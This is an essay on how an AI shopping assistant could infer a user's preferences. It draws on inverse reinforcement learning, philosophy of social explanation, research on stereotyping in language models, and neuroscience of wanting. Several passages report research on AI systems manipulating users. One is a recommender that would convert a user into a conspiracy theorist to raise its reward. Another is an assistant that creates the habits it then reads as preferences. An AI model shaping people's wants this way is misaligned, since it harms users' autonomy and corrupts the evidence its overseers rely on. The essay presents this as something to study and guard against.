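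Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that Dietrich and List never explain what makes a property salient. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for its taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is the only salient property predicts the same choice. We could rule it out by changing the cups, but an assistant that has only past orders can't do that. Schwarz also argues that the theory omits an important kind of reason. Someone might buy coffee because it will keep them awake in a meeting. This reason concerns how the purchase will lead to something they care about, rather than being a feature they ultimately care about. De Font-Reaulx's formula covers this kind of reason, so an assistant would do well to use the formula to infer what a drink is for and salience to explain why that purpose matters at the time.

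### Why behaviour fits any desire

All of these methods assume a planner, and with it how rational Dana is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to learn the planner, including all her biases, as well as her desires.

Suppose the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair fits if p, given R, produces the policy. But every reward function forms a fitting pair with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway.

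Suppose Dana's policy is to tap yes whenever the monthly reminder appears. At least three simple pairs fit it perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants every crate she orders |
| Anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid every crate she orders |
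| Hard-coded: taps yes whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines of code to produce each of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are about as simple as any that fit can be.

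The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to give its size and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, but they don't prove it. They also show, without relying on this conjecture, that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. So even if we could find the true pair by favouring simplicity, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from a pair in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

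The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which a single character encodes the true pair. This loophole is small because choosing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

The hard-coded planner with zero reward is in effect a mechanical explanation. A preference for simplicity would make it a leading explanation of anyone's behavior, including that of someone who stays up all night for a purpose they can explain in detail. It is also less informative than a real explanation by habit, because a psychologist who attributes Dana's order to a habit can use what is known about cues to predict what she will do when the reminder stops, while the hard-coded planner only lists what she will do.

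Despite the theorem, an assistant can find out what Dana's orders depend on. If she orders whenever the reminder appears and never otherwise, with or without a deadline, enough observation can establish that the reminder triggers her orders. But the assistant cannot tell from her behaviour whether the reminder helps her get something she wants or leads her to buy something she doesn't, unless it makes an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her wants. Armstrong illustrates the problem with a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The outsider may have overridden the machine's preferences, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys, and all three descriptions fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that shows people manipulative advertisements could conclude from their purchases that they really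 like the products.

Asking Dana what she wants doesn't avoid the theorem either, because what she would say is part of her policy. Her saying "I want energy drinks" is evidence that she wants them only if we assume that people tend to say what they want.

### The assumptions people share

In the discussion of his post, Armstrong argues that a few obvious assumptions eliminate some wrong explanations of people's choices but leave a great many, and that adding enough assumptions amounts to writing out the right answer by hand. He is replying to suggestions that a few would be enough. One commenter describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it, when self-injury was also possible, and says this is surely enough to reject the anti-rational planner. Another suggests assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want and that what they want is fairly simple,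 but notes that the method would then tend to mistake a means, such as having more resources, for an end.

Armstrong is probably right about learning everything a person values, which is the task the theorem concerns. Dana's assistant has a much smaller task. It can assume that she usually wants what she orders, that she prefers to finish her work, and that she makes certain familiar mistakes. It then only has to decide whether coffee would be good enough.

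Armstrong has also given a more hopeful reply, which starts from a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it with only one unlikely holding. She may call because she wants to win money and trusts her cards. Or she may call because she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and believes from his confidence that he has the winning hand. The call is rational in both cases, although the two desires are opposites here.

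Critics observed that we could easily tell which Alice we were dealing with by watching how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees, but says we can do this because observers already share assumptions about how people work. For example, people largely agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. Inferring preferences is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers can find the assumptions people already use and build them into the system.

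A commenter objects that these assumptions are inside people's heads and as hard to identify from behaviour as preferences are. Armstrong concedes that they are no easier to find, but expects to make progress by looking at how people think as well as what they do. For example, Alice is after money if her decision process estimates her chances from the cards, and after Bob if it estimates them from his manner. The commenter replies that neuroscience is nowhere near able to do this for a human brain.

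The objection is strong against extracting the assumptions from brains, but developers can also write them down, as Baker's team and Evans's did. A more serious practical problem is that people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An assistant that interprets Dana by one culture's common sense may be confidently wrong about her if she comes from another.

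*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their social surroundings, and construct preferences as they go from memories, social context and identity. It argues that this theory explains the same behaviour as utility maximisation with fewer assumptions, so we should prefer it by Occam's razor. This may be right as a theory of what produces behaviour, and it makes the social level much more important. But an assistant still has to decide what would serve Dana, and the simplest explanation of her behaviour may not show this.

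### What better assumptions can recover

Recent work on identifiability shows that what behaviour can reveal in principle depends heavily on the planner, and that some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for a person who plans ahead using a version of the Boltzmann rule. Behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", a bonus that the person receives on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. For example, leaving discounting aside, one reward function might give Dana 5 for finishing the report. Another might also give her 3 when the crate arrives and take the 3 back when she has used it up. Both lead to the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from her orders whether she values having the crate for its own sake or only for what it leads to. De Font-Reaulx's formula depends on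 that distinction. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers can resolve ambiguities of this type by watching a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in their own result is worse because observing more environments doesn't resolve it.

People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who is, for example, trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing the person's most recent choice, but no method can reliably recover how much the person values the other options. If the learner's choices instead approach the Boltzmann rule over time, and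 the observer knows β, the observer can recover the value of every option, apart from a constant added to all of them.

The difference comes from the assumption about mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, people keep choosing worse options at a rate that reveals how much worse those options are, while a no-regret learner may stop choosing them. This matters when the shop runs out of energy drinks, Dana's favourite. If the assistant knows only that she likes them best, it can't tell whether coffee is a close second or something she can't stand. The Boltzmann rule gives it an estimate, but that estimate is accurate only to the extent that the rule describes how Dana chooses.

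*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that modelling people's systematic irrationality can reveal more about their rewards than assuming perfect rationality. Some earlier methods fit a single assumed level of rationality, β, to all of a person's answers, but this paper varies β by response. An assistant could similarly give less weight to a tap on a reminder than to an order that Dana searched for and typed.

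The methods also work well in some large practical applications. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review research from economics and computer science and find that both fields face the problem that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. They nevertheless report that a Google Maps team learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Route-finding is a favourable case because we can safely assume that nearly everyone who asks for directions wants to arrive, whereas shopping has no single aim that is as safe to assume.

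When behaviour fits several explanations, an assistant can sometimes act without choosing between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the identifiability problem to an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about what causes what. The paper works out which actions remain possible given everything the observer doesn't know, without first listing every model that fits. An assistant could similarly check whether the explanations it can't rule out lead to the same conclusion about a particular act. Whether Dana wants the crate for the report, for her team or out of habit, she would probably want to know that it won't arrive until Thursday.

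## Social explanations: norms, circumstances and group membership

Inverse planning explains Dana's order by her own beliefs and desires, but other people may be part of the reason. "Her team drinks them" could mean any of three things. She may be responding to a norm, a custom her colleagues expect her to follow. Her circumstances may leave her little else to choose, for example because the office pays only for energy drinks. Or the assistant may know only that she belongs to a group whose members often want energy drinks.

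If Dana orders energy drinks because the office limits which drinks it pays for, she might switch if it began paying for coffee too, but she would stay with energy drinks if her colleagues all switched to tea. If she is following her colleagues' custom, she probably wouldn't switch to coffee, but she would switch to tea when they did. Group membership alone predicts neither change, because it doesn't explain why the group's members want what they want.

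### When the options do the explaining

Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, develops an example of Garfinkel's in which a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. A good explanation of her grade has to include both that hers was the best exam and that the grading scheme allowed a single A. Her exam was original and thoughtful, but this doesn't explain her grade, since several students could have written exams like that.

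A structural explanation accounts for what happens to something by its place in a larger whole whose parts constrain each other. Haslanger's simplest case is a dog treat stuffed into a ball that rolls into a gully. The treat ended up in the gully because it was inside the ball, so there is no need to trace its path through the air. Sterken points out that this explanation is simpler, applies to anything else put in the ball, and shows how to keep the treat out of the gully.

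Haslanger's main case is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa quits her job. She wanted what was best for her family, but Larry may have wanted that too, so her desire doesn't explain why she quit and he didn't. The wage gap and the lack of affordable childcare do explain it, and they would probably lead a woman with a different personality to the same decision. Haslanger says that circumstances "canalized" Lisa's desires, but still considers her choice compatible with rationality and autonomy.

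Some philosophers object that structures can affect what people do only through their minds. Lisa, for example, had to know what childcare cost. Haslanger accepts that beliefs may play this part, but replies that the structure explains why Lisa has those beliefs and why so many women in her position make the same choice. Haslanger also denies that social constraints work only through expectations of praise and blame. She won't cook idli, a South Indian steamed cake, if her household doesn't eat it, but she also won't cook it if she has no steamer. The philosopher Lauren Ross develops the idea by treating social structure as a causal constraint.

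Dana may want to stay awake and also know that the office pays only for energy drinks. The structural explanation, the office's rule, is more useful to an assistant deciding what to remember, because it implies that her orders are weak evidence of her tastes and may change as soon as the rule does.

### Group membership as a prior

Haslanger contrasts the ball with a handful of loose treats. If someone throws the handful towards the gully, the fact that a treat was in the handful explains almost nothing about where it landed, because the other treats did not constrain its path. Dana's team may be like the ball, since its members see what she drinks and order together, while "office workers in their twenties" is more like the handful.

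Membership of such a group can still be evidence. Suppose 70% of people in Dana's age group and occupation like energy drinks. An assistant that knows nothing else about her can reasonably start with a probability of 0.7 that she does. It then learns that she turned down a free can at lunch, which 20% of people who like the drinks would do and 80% of people who don't. The probability falls to:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37

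One fact about Dana has outweighed the group's 70% figure, which was only a prior. The figure also didn't show what her liking for energy drinks would depend on. People in the occupation might share a custom or have few alternatives, or people who already liked energy drinks might have been more likely to enter it.

Averages over everyone have a similar weakness. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will favour directness and serve the minority badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues from cases like this that models should learn what each user wants.

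### Saying one thing and wanting another

Norms can change what people say they want without changing what they want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences because of perceived social pressure. He argues that people decide what to say in public by weighing what they would gain from the outcome, how their words will affect their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. One person rarely changes the outcome in a large group, so reputation often decides what people say. A team can therefore keep ordering a drink that most members dislike, with each person taking the others' orders as a sign that they enjoy it.

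An assistant could look for this by comparing what Dana orders in the team's shared channel with what she orders in private. If she chooses tea in private, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she really wants tea at team sessions. She may care more about not standing out than about the taste, and changing her entry on the team's order would reveal what she had chosen to hide. The assistant could send tea to her home and leave the team's order alone.

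### Wants that adjust to narrow options

Circumstances can also change the want itself. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is possible through a process the person doesn't control or notice. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can have. He was criticizing the view that a good society satisfies people's wants. On that view, there is no reason to let the fox have grapes he no longer wants.

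In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge what people are owed by whether they are content, and proposes a list of capabilities, including bodily health, that everyone should have.

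Critics worry that this allows outsiders to dismiss what poor people say they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to the idea that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, because many are knowingly bargaining. A woman who eats less than her husband, for example, may be protecting her place in the household, which she depends on for much else. Khader reserves the label "inappropriately adaptive" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that would probably change under better ones. Even then, the right response is to deliberate with the person about what they want rather than overrule them.

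Khader's account is the most useful of the three for an assistant. A want isn't suspect just because it formed when options were narrow, since everyone's wants formed that way. If Dana came to like energy drinks because the office supplied nothing else, she still likes them, and the assistant has no reason to give that less weight. It should only be less confident that she would go on liking them if she had more choice. But if she says she doesn't mind working until four every morning, the assistant could reasonably ask whether she would choose those hours if her job allowed others, because they threaten her health.

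### Mistaking circumstances for character

People who explain someone else's behaviour often overlook the circumstances. Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' true attitudes on a scale from 10 to 70, with higher scores more favourable to Castro. When the students believed the writers had chosen their side, they put the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. When they believed an instructor had assigned the sides, they made too little allowance for it and still put the writers at about 44 and 23.

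The psychologist Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error in 1977. A Lumen Learning psychology textbook describes a quiz study in which one student, Joe, made up the hardest questions he could from his own obscure knowledge, and another, Stan, could answer only one of five. Other students rated Joe as significantly more intelligent, although anyone setting the questions would have had the same advantage.

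Malle's 2006 meta-analysis counts against the related claim that people attribute other people's behaviour to character more readily than their own. But it doesn't overturn the essay study, which tested whether readers infer too much about a writer's attitude. Malle's supplement, *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis*, lists nine articles that he left out because they concerned inferences about traits or attitudes.

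An assistant makes the same mistake as the essay readers when it treats an order from a one-item menu as evidence that the user strongly likes the item. Telling the assistant that the menu had only one item may not prevent this, since the readers made their mistake despite knowing about the assignment.

### When a purpose shapes both the request and the rating

Preference data can hide circumstances more subtly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A language model produces two responses, Y and Y′, to a prompt X. The person assigns each response an unobserved reward, R or R′, and these rewards determine L, the record of which response the person preferred. A variable C, representing something about the person, such as their expertise or objective, has arrows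 to both rewards. When people write their own prompts, C also has an arrow to X.

C is then a confounder, a common cause that can make two things go together when neither causes the other. For example, doctors tend to ask about niche medical topics and to prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model that has no information about who is asking may learn to reward jargon in answers to niche questions, even when the person asking is a frightened patient. If researchers assigned prompts at random, the arrow from C to X would disappear. Doctors and patients would still prefer different answers, but the topic of a question would no longer indicate who asked it.

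This can easily happen in shopping. If people with deadlines tend to order late at night and choose the fastest delivery, a model may learn that late-night orders are urgent. It would then pay extra to rush a crate that Dana orders at 11 p.m., even though the crate is for a team session next week.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset with two kinds of prompt: requests for help and attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. The original labels compare responses to the first kind for helpfulness and responses to the second for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels that compare the responses to each kind by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then build training sets in which the objective matched the kind of prompt in anywhere from 50% of cases, where there is no confounding, to 100%.

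They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples at each setting and gave each model the objective used for every label. The base model processed the text and the objective together. The multihead model first formed a summary of the text and then scored it separately for each objective. The adversarial model was a multihead model with an added penalty when the objective could be inferred from its summary. The table shows their accuracy on new examples in which prompt and objective did not match. Guessing would score 50%.

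| Matching examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. Without any, all three models did little better than guessing. Yet they scored 64.1%, 67.9% and 68.4% on matched examples, so a developer who tested them only on this usual kind of data would have thought the adversarial model was the best.

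Real systems face a harder problem because nobody tells them the user's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for short rationales and varying one feature of a response at a time. Rationales have the weaknesses of any stated reason, but a deadline is something Dana can report. The assistant could also occasionally offer slow, cheap delivery late at night and see which users choose it.

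### Stereotypes in language models

Language models can also guess a user's group from incidental details and then assume the user wants what that group typically wants. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small open models with scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations mentioned items that people associate with a particular group, such as beer with men. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to identify the group the model had assigned to the user. In Gemma 2, the probe indicated an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones.

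Even after users stated their gender, Llama 3.1's internal activity indicated the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations where they then mentioned interests stereotypical of another gender. Asking the models would not have revealed their guesses about users who hadn't stated their identity. When such users asked what their race or gender was, for instance, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

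An assistant's guesses about a user's group membership can affect its recommendations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five open models on pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to race, gender or age, then asked for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted none. Removing the internal signal that a cue produced often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. That instruction sometimes increased the stereotyping.

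Larger models stereotype too. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict how 1,000 people had answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Giving GPT-5.1 a person's age, education, occupation and similar details raised the average correlation between its predictions and the person's answers only from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, its predictions were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about 50% of the time.

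A forecaster who knows only someone's group should guess near its centre, so this isn't necessarily bad prediction. It does show that the profile gave the model a prior about the group but little knowledge of the person. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%, and they recommend that assistants remember individual interactions rather than demographic labels. The advice is sensible, but their main experiment gives it limited support. GPT-5.1's correlation also fell, to 0.539 with conversations about careers and 0.574 with conversations about investment, so its predictions moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. Another model had written the users' side of these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little about anyone's own values.

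Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 agents personas of different races, genders and political views, and found 506 everyday situations in which the groups chose differently. Across 20 choices between formal and informal ways of getting in touch, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. The researchers searched deliberately for such cases and assigned the identities themselves, so the results don't show how often an assistant would stereotype a real user. They also asked 500 people which cases most needed review. Some participants accepted a stereotype because it seemed realistic to them, so human reviewers may miss stereotypes they share.

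In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to match short texts to three real people, and most were confidently wrong about the one item in which a young person had written formally. The test was very small, but an assistant could easily make the same error with Dana, whose messages at 11 p.m. may not resemble her writing at noon. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of what models remember about users from incidental sights and sounds, found cases in which a model filled a gap in the evidence with a stereotype about the user's occupation. It recommends a high threshold for turning weak cues into lasting memories. Without one, an assistant that stores "works in software, likes energy drinks" will find that belief in its notes next month and treat it as evidence.

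### The assistant as a social cause

An assistant that talks to Dana every day becomes part of her social situation and may cause some of the wants it is trying to infer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by letting the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this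 objective.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would work to keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Planning only one step ahead also fails in some cases, because clickbait brings its reward immediately and does its damage later.

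Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to influence someone only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, no action by the system meets that condition. The researchers doubt that any objective will be right in general, but point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

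The same incentive could arise in Dana's case without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant whenever she accepts a suggestion, and it learns to suggest energy drinks late in the evening. After a few months, she expects the suggestion and accepts it at once, and her colleagues have copied her. Her order history now looks like strong evidence of a stable preference, but the assistant helped create both the preference and the custom that supports it.

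Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An assistant can't observe that directly, but it can record which orders followed its own suggestions and give them less weight, as with taps on the shop's reminder. With her agreement, it could also stop making the suggestion for a few weeks and see whether she still asks for the drinks.

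## Biological and mechanical explanations: drives, habits and defaults

A run of bad nights or a monthly reminder, like the assistant's own suggestions, can change what Dana asks for without giving her a reason she could name. Biological and mechanical explanations cite such causes. Some point to something she would like help with, such as a headache, while others only make her next order easier to predict.

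### What a drive is for

Someone with a fever shivers and asks for another blanket. We could explain the fever by how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature, or by the advantage fevers gave the patient's ancestors. The biologist Ernst Mayr called the bodily mechanism a proximate cause and the evolutionary history an ultimate cause. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) explains how Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded Mayr's distinction into four questions in 1963. The table applies the four questions to fever, Nesse's example, and to Dana's sleepiness.

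| Question | Fever | Dana's sleepiness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (proximate) | How the body detects infection and raises its temperature | How adenosine builds up while she is awake |
| Development (proximate) | How these mechanisms form as a person grows | How her sleep has changed since childhood |
| Evolutionary history | How the mechanisms arose in earlier species | How sleep arose in earlier species |
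| Adaptive significance | How having fevers affected survival and reproduction | How sleeping affected survival and reproduction |

Some biologists want to drop Mayr's terms. *More on how and why* calls them ambiguous and notes that even two commentaries defending "ultimate causation" disagreed about what it was. But the article still recommends that biologists distinguish cause, function and evolutionary history. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* finds that both sides in a dispute about human cooperation also agree that these should be distinguished.

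An assistant needs the distinction because the function of a person's drive need not be one of that person's aims. Mayr's example was a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in August. Warblers migrate because ancestors that migrated reproduced successfully. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out, this explanation doesn't require the bird to have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal. People do have goals, but these need not include the functions of their drives. A patient who asks for something to bring down a fever wants it lowered, even if the fever is helping to fight the infection.

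Substitutes can help show whether the evolutionary function of a taste is also a person's aim. A taste for sweetness probably evolved because sugar was a useful source of energy. If Dana wanted that energy, a sugar-free drink would disappoint her, yet many people choose sugar-free drinks on purpose. Evolutionary explanations also rarely help with the contrasts an assistant needs to explain. Dana shares her evolutionary history with her colleagues, so it can't explain why she ordered and they didn't, or why she ordered tonight.

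### Wanting without liking

Proximate explanations are more useful, and one of them casts doubt on the assumption that people pursue things because they like them. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that experiments on rats changed their minds about dopamine, a brain chemical that they and many other neuroscientists had long thought produced pleasure.

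The researchers used facial expressions to judge whether rats liked a taste. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily. But they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without seeming to like it more. Evidence from people fits this pattern. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were too apathetic to seek out such treats.

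Berridge calls the pull that depends on dopamine incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a desire that someone has thought about. Usually the two go together, and the pull makes the considered desire more urgent, but in addiction they can separate. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive for months or years, so that sights and places associated with the drug exert a stronger pull. The drug need not become more pleasant. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

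Two experiments show how far the separation can go. In one, researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. In the other, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

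The strength of the pull also depends on the state of the body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which a natural appetite for salt or a dose of amphetamine strengthened the response to a reward cue. The salt appetite also increased liking, so only the amphetamine result separates wanting from liking. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports a similar effect in thirsty people who saw pictures of faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay more for it than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces didn't change the mood people reported, and people who weren't thirsty didn't respond this way.

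Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are separate processes. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as goals, and that a single specification makes an animal both work for a goal and respond emotionally on reaching it. This would be efficient for evolution, and it is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to match most of the time. But it doesn't rule out wanting without liking, and the rats at the shock rod suggest that this can happen.

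Preference learning measures what someone pursues, which may not be what they enjoy. A reward function fitted to those rats' behaviour would give the shock rod a high value, and one fitted to the thirsty volunteers' offers would give the same drink different values depending on which faces they had seen. So if Dana orders quickly and often, that is better evidence that something draws her to the drinks than that she enjoys them. The assistant could learn more about her enjoyment by asking how she liked the last crate.

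The assistant shouldn't conclude that she is addicted. Robinson and Berridge stress that most people who take drugs do so for ordinary reasons, such as fitting in or relieving stress, and may never become sensitised. They also doubt the older view that people with addictions mainly want to avoid withdrawal, since people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. But they accept that many people do take drugs to relieve it. If withdrawal is behind Dana's order, the want should fade within days or weeks of her giving up caffeine. A sensitised response would last much longer but would come in bursts, when she saw the brand or walked into the office where she usually drinks it.

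### More use, less benefit

Online platforms judge what people want largely by what they pursue, as measured by what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

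Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts the preferences of system 2 as what the person actually wants. It makes four assumptions about a session:

1. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform at all, allowing for what system 1 will do there.
2. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W.
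3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Their assumptions lead to two formulas:

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

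expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user consumes after system 2 has lost interest. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose Dana takes a break from her report to watch short videos. Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.75, so she wants to watch four videos on average and gains 1 from each.

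| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | Average benefit to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, her viewing doubles while her benefit falls to nothing. Then she stops visiting. A platform that measured only viewing time would see steady improvement followed by a sudden loss. This resembles the familiar case of a heavy user who deletes their account.

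Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.8 because the videos hold her interest for longer, she again watches five videos on average, but her benefit is 5 rather than 3. The platform couldn't distinguish this improvement from the rise in p to 0.5 by session length alone.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, either, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose v is 2 + p, so the average video gains value as p rises. Dana benefits most when p is 0.5, where she watches five videos for a benefit of 5. Her sessions are longest when p is about 0.88, where she watches between 11 and 12 videos and gains nothing overall.

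The platform in this model is designed only to make its users better off, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in meant to help users would make the same mistake if it reordered content by what the user had engaged with. Dana's assistant would also make it if it chose what to offer her based on how much she takes. The effects of design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, depend on the content, just as automatic refills do less harm with salad than with chips.

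The model is deliberately simple, assuming that items don't depend on one another and that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. More controversially, it treats the reflective system's judgment as the measure of what is good for the person, much as Evans and colleagues did when they treated the pull of the donut shop as a bias. Berridge's standard is different. Dana could like the tenth video while reflectively wishing she had stopped at four, and neither the neuroscience nor the model's arithmetic can establish whether her liking or her reflective judgment should count.

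### Effects on the person explained

A biological explanation can also change how people regard the person it describes. Most of the evidence concerns mental disorders. *The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined the results of 28 experiments on "biogenetic" explanations, which cite genes, the brain or biology in general. These explanations reduced blame but made people more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to see those with disorders as dangerous.

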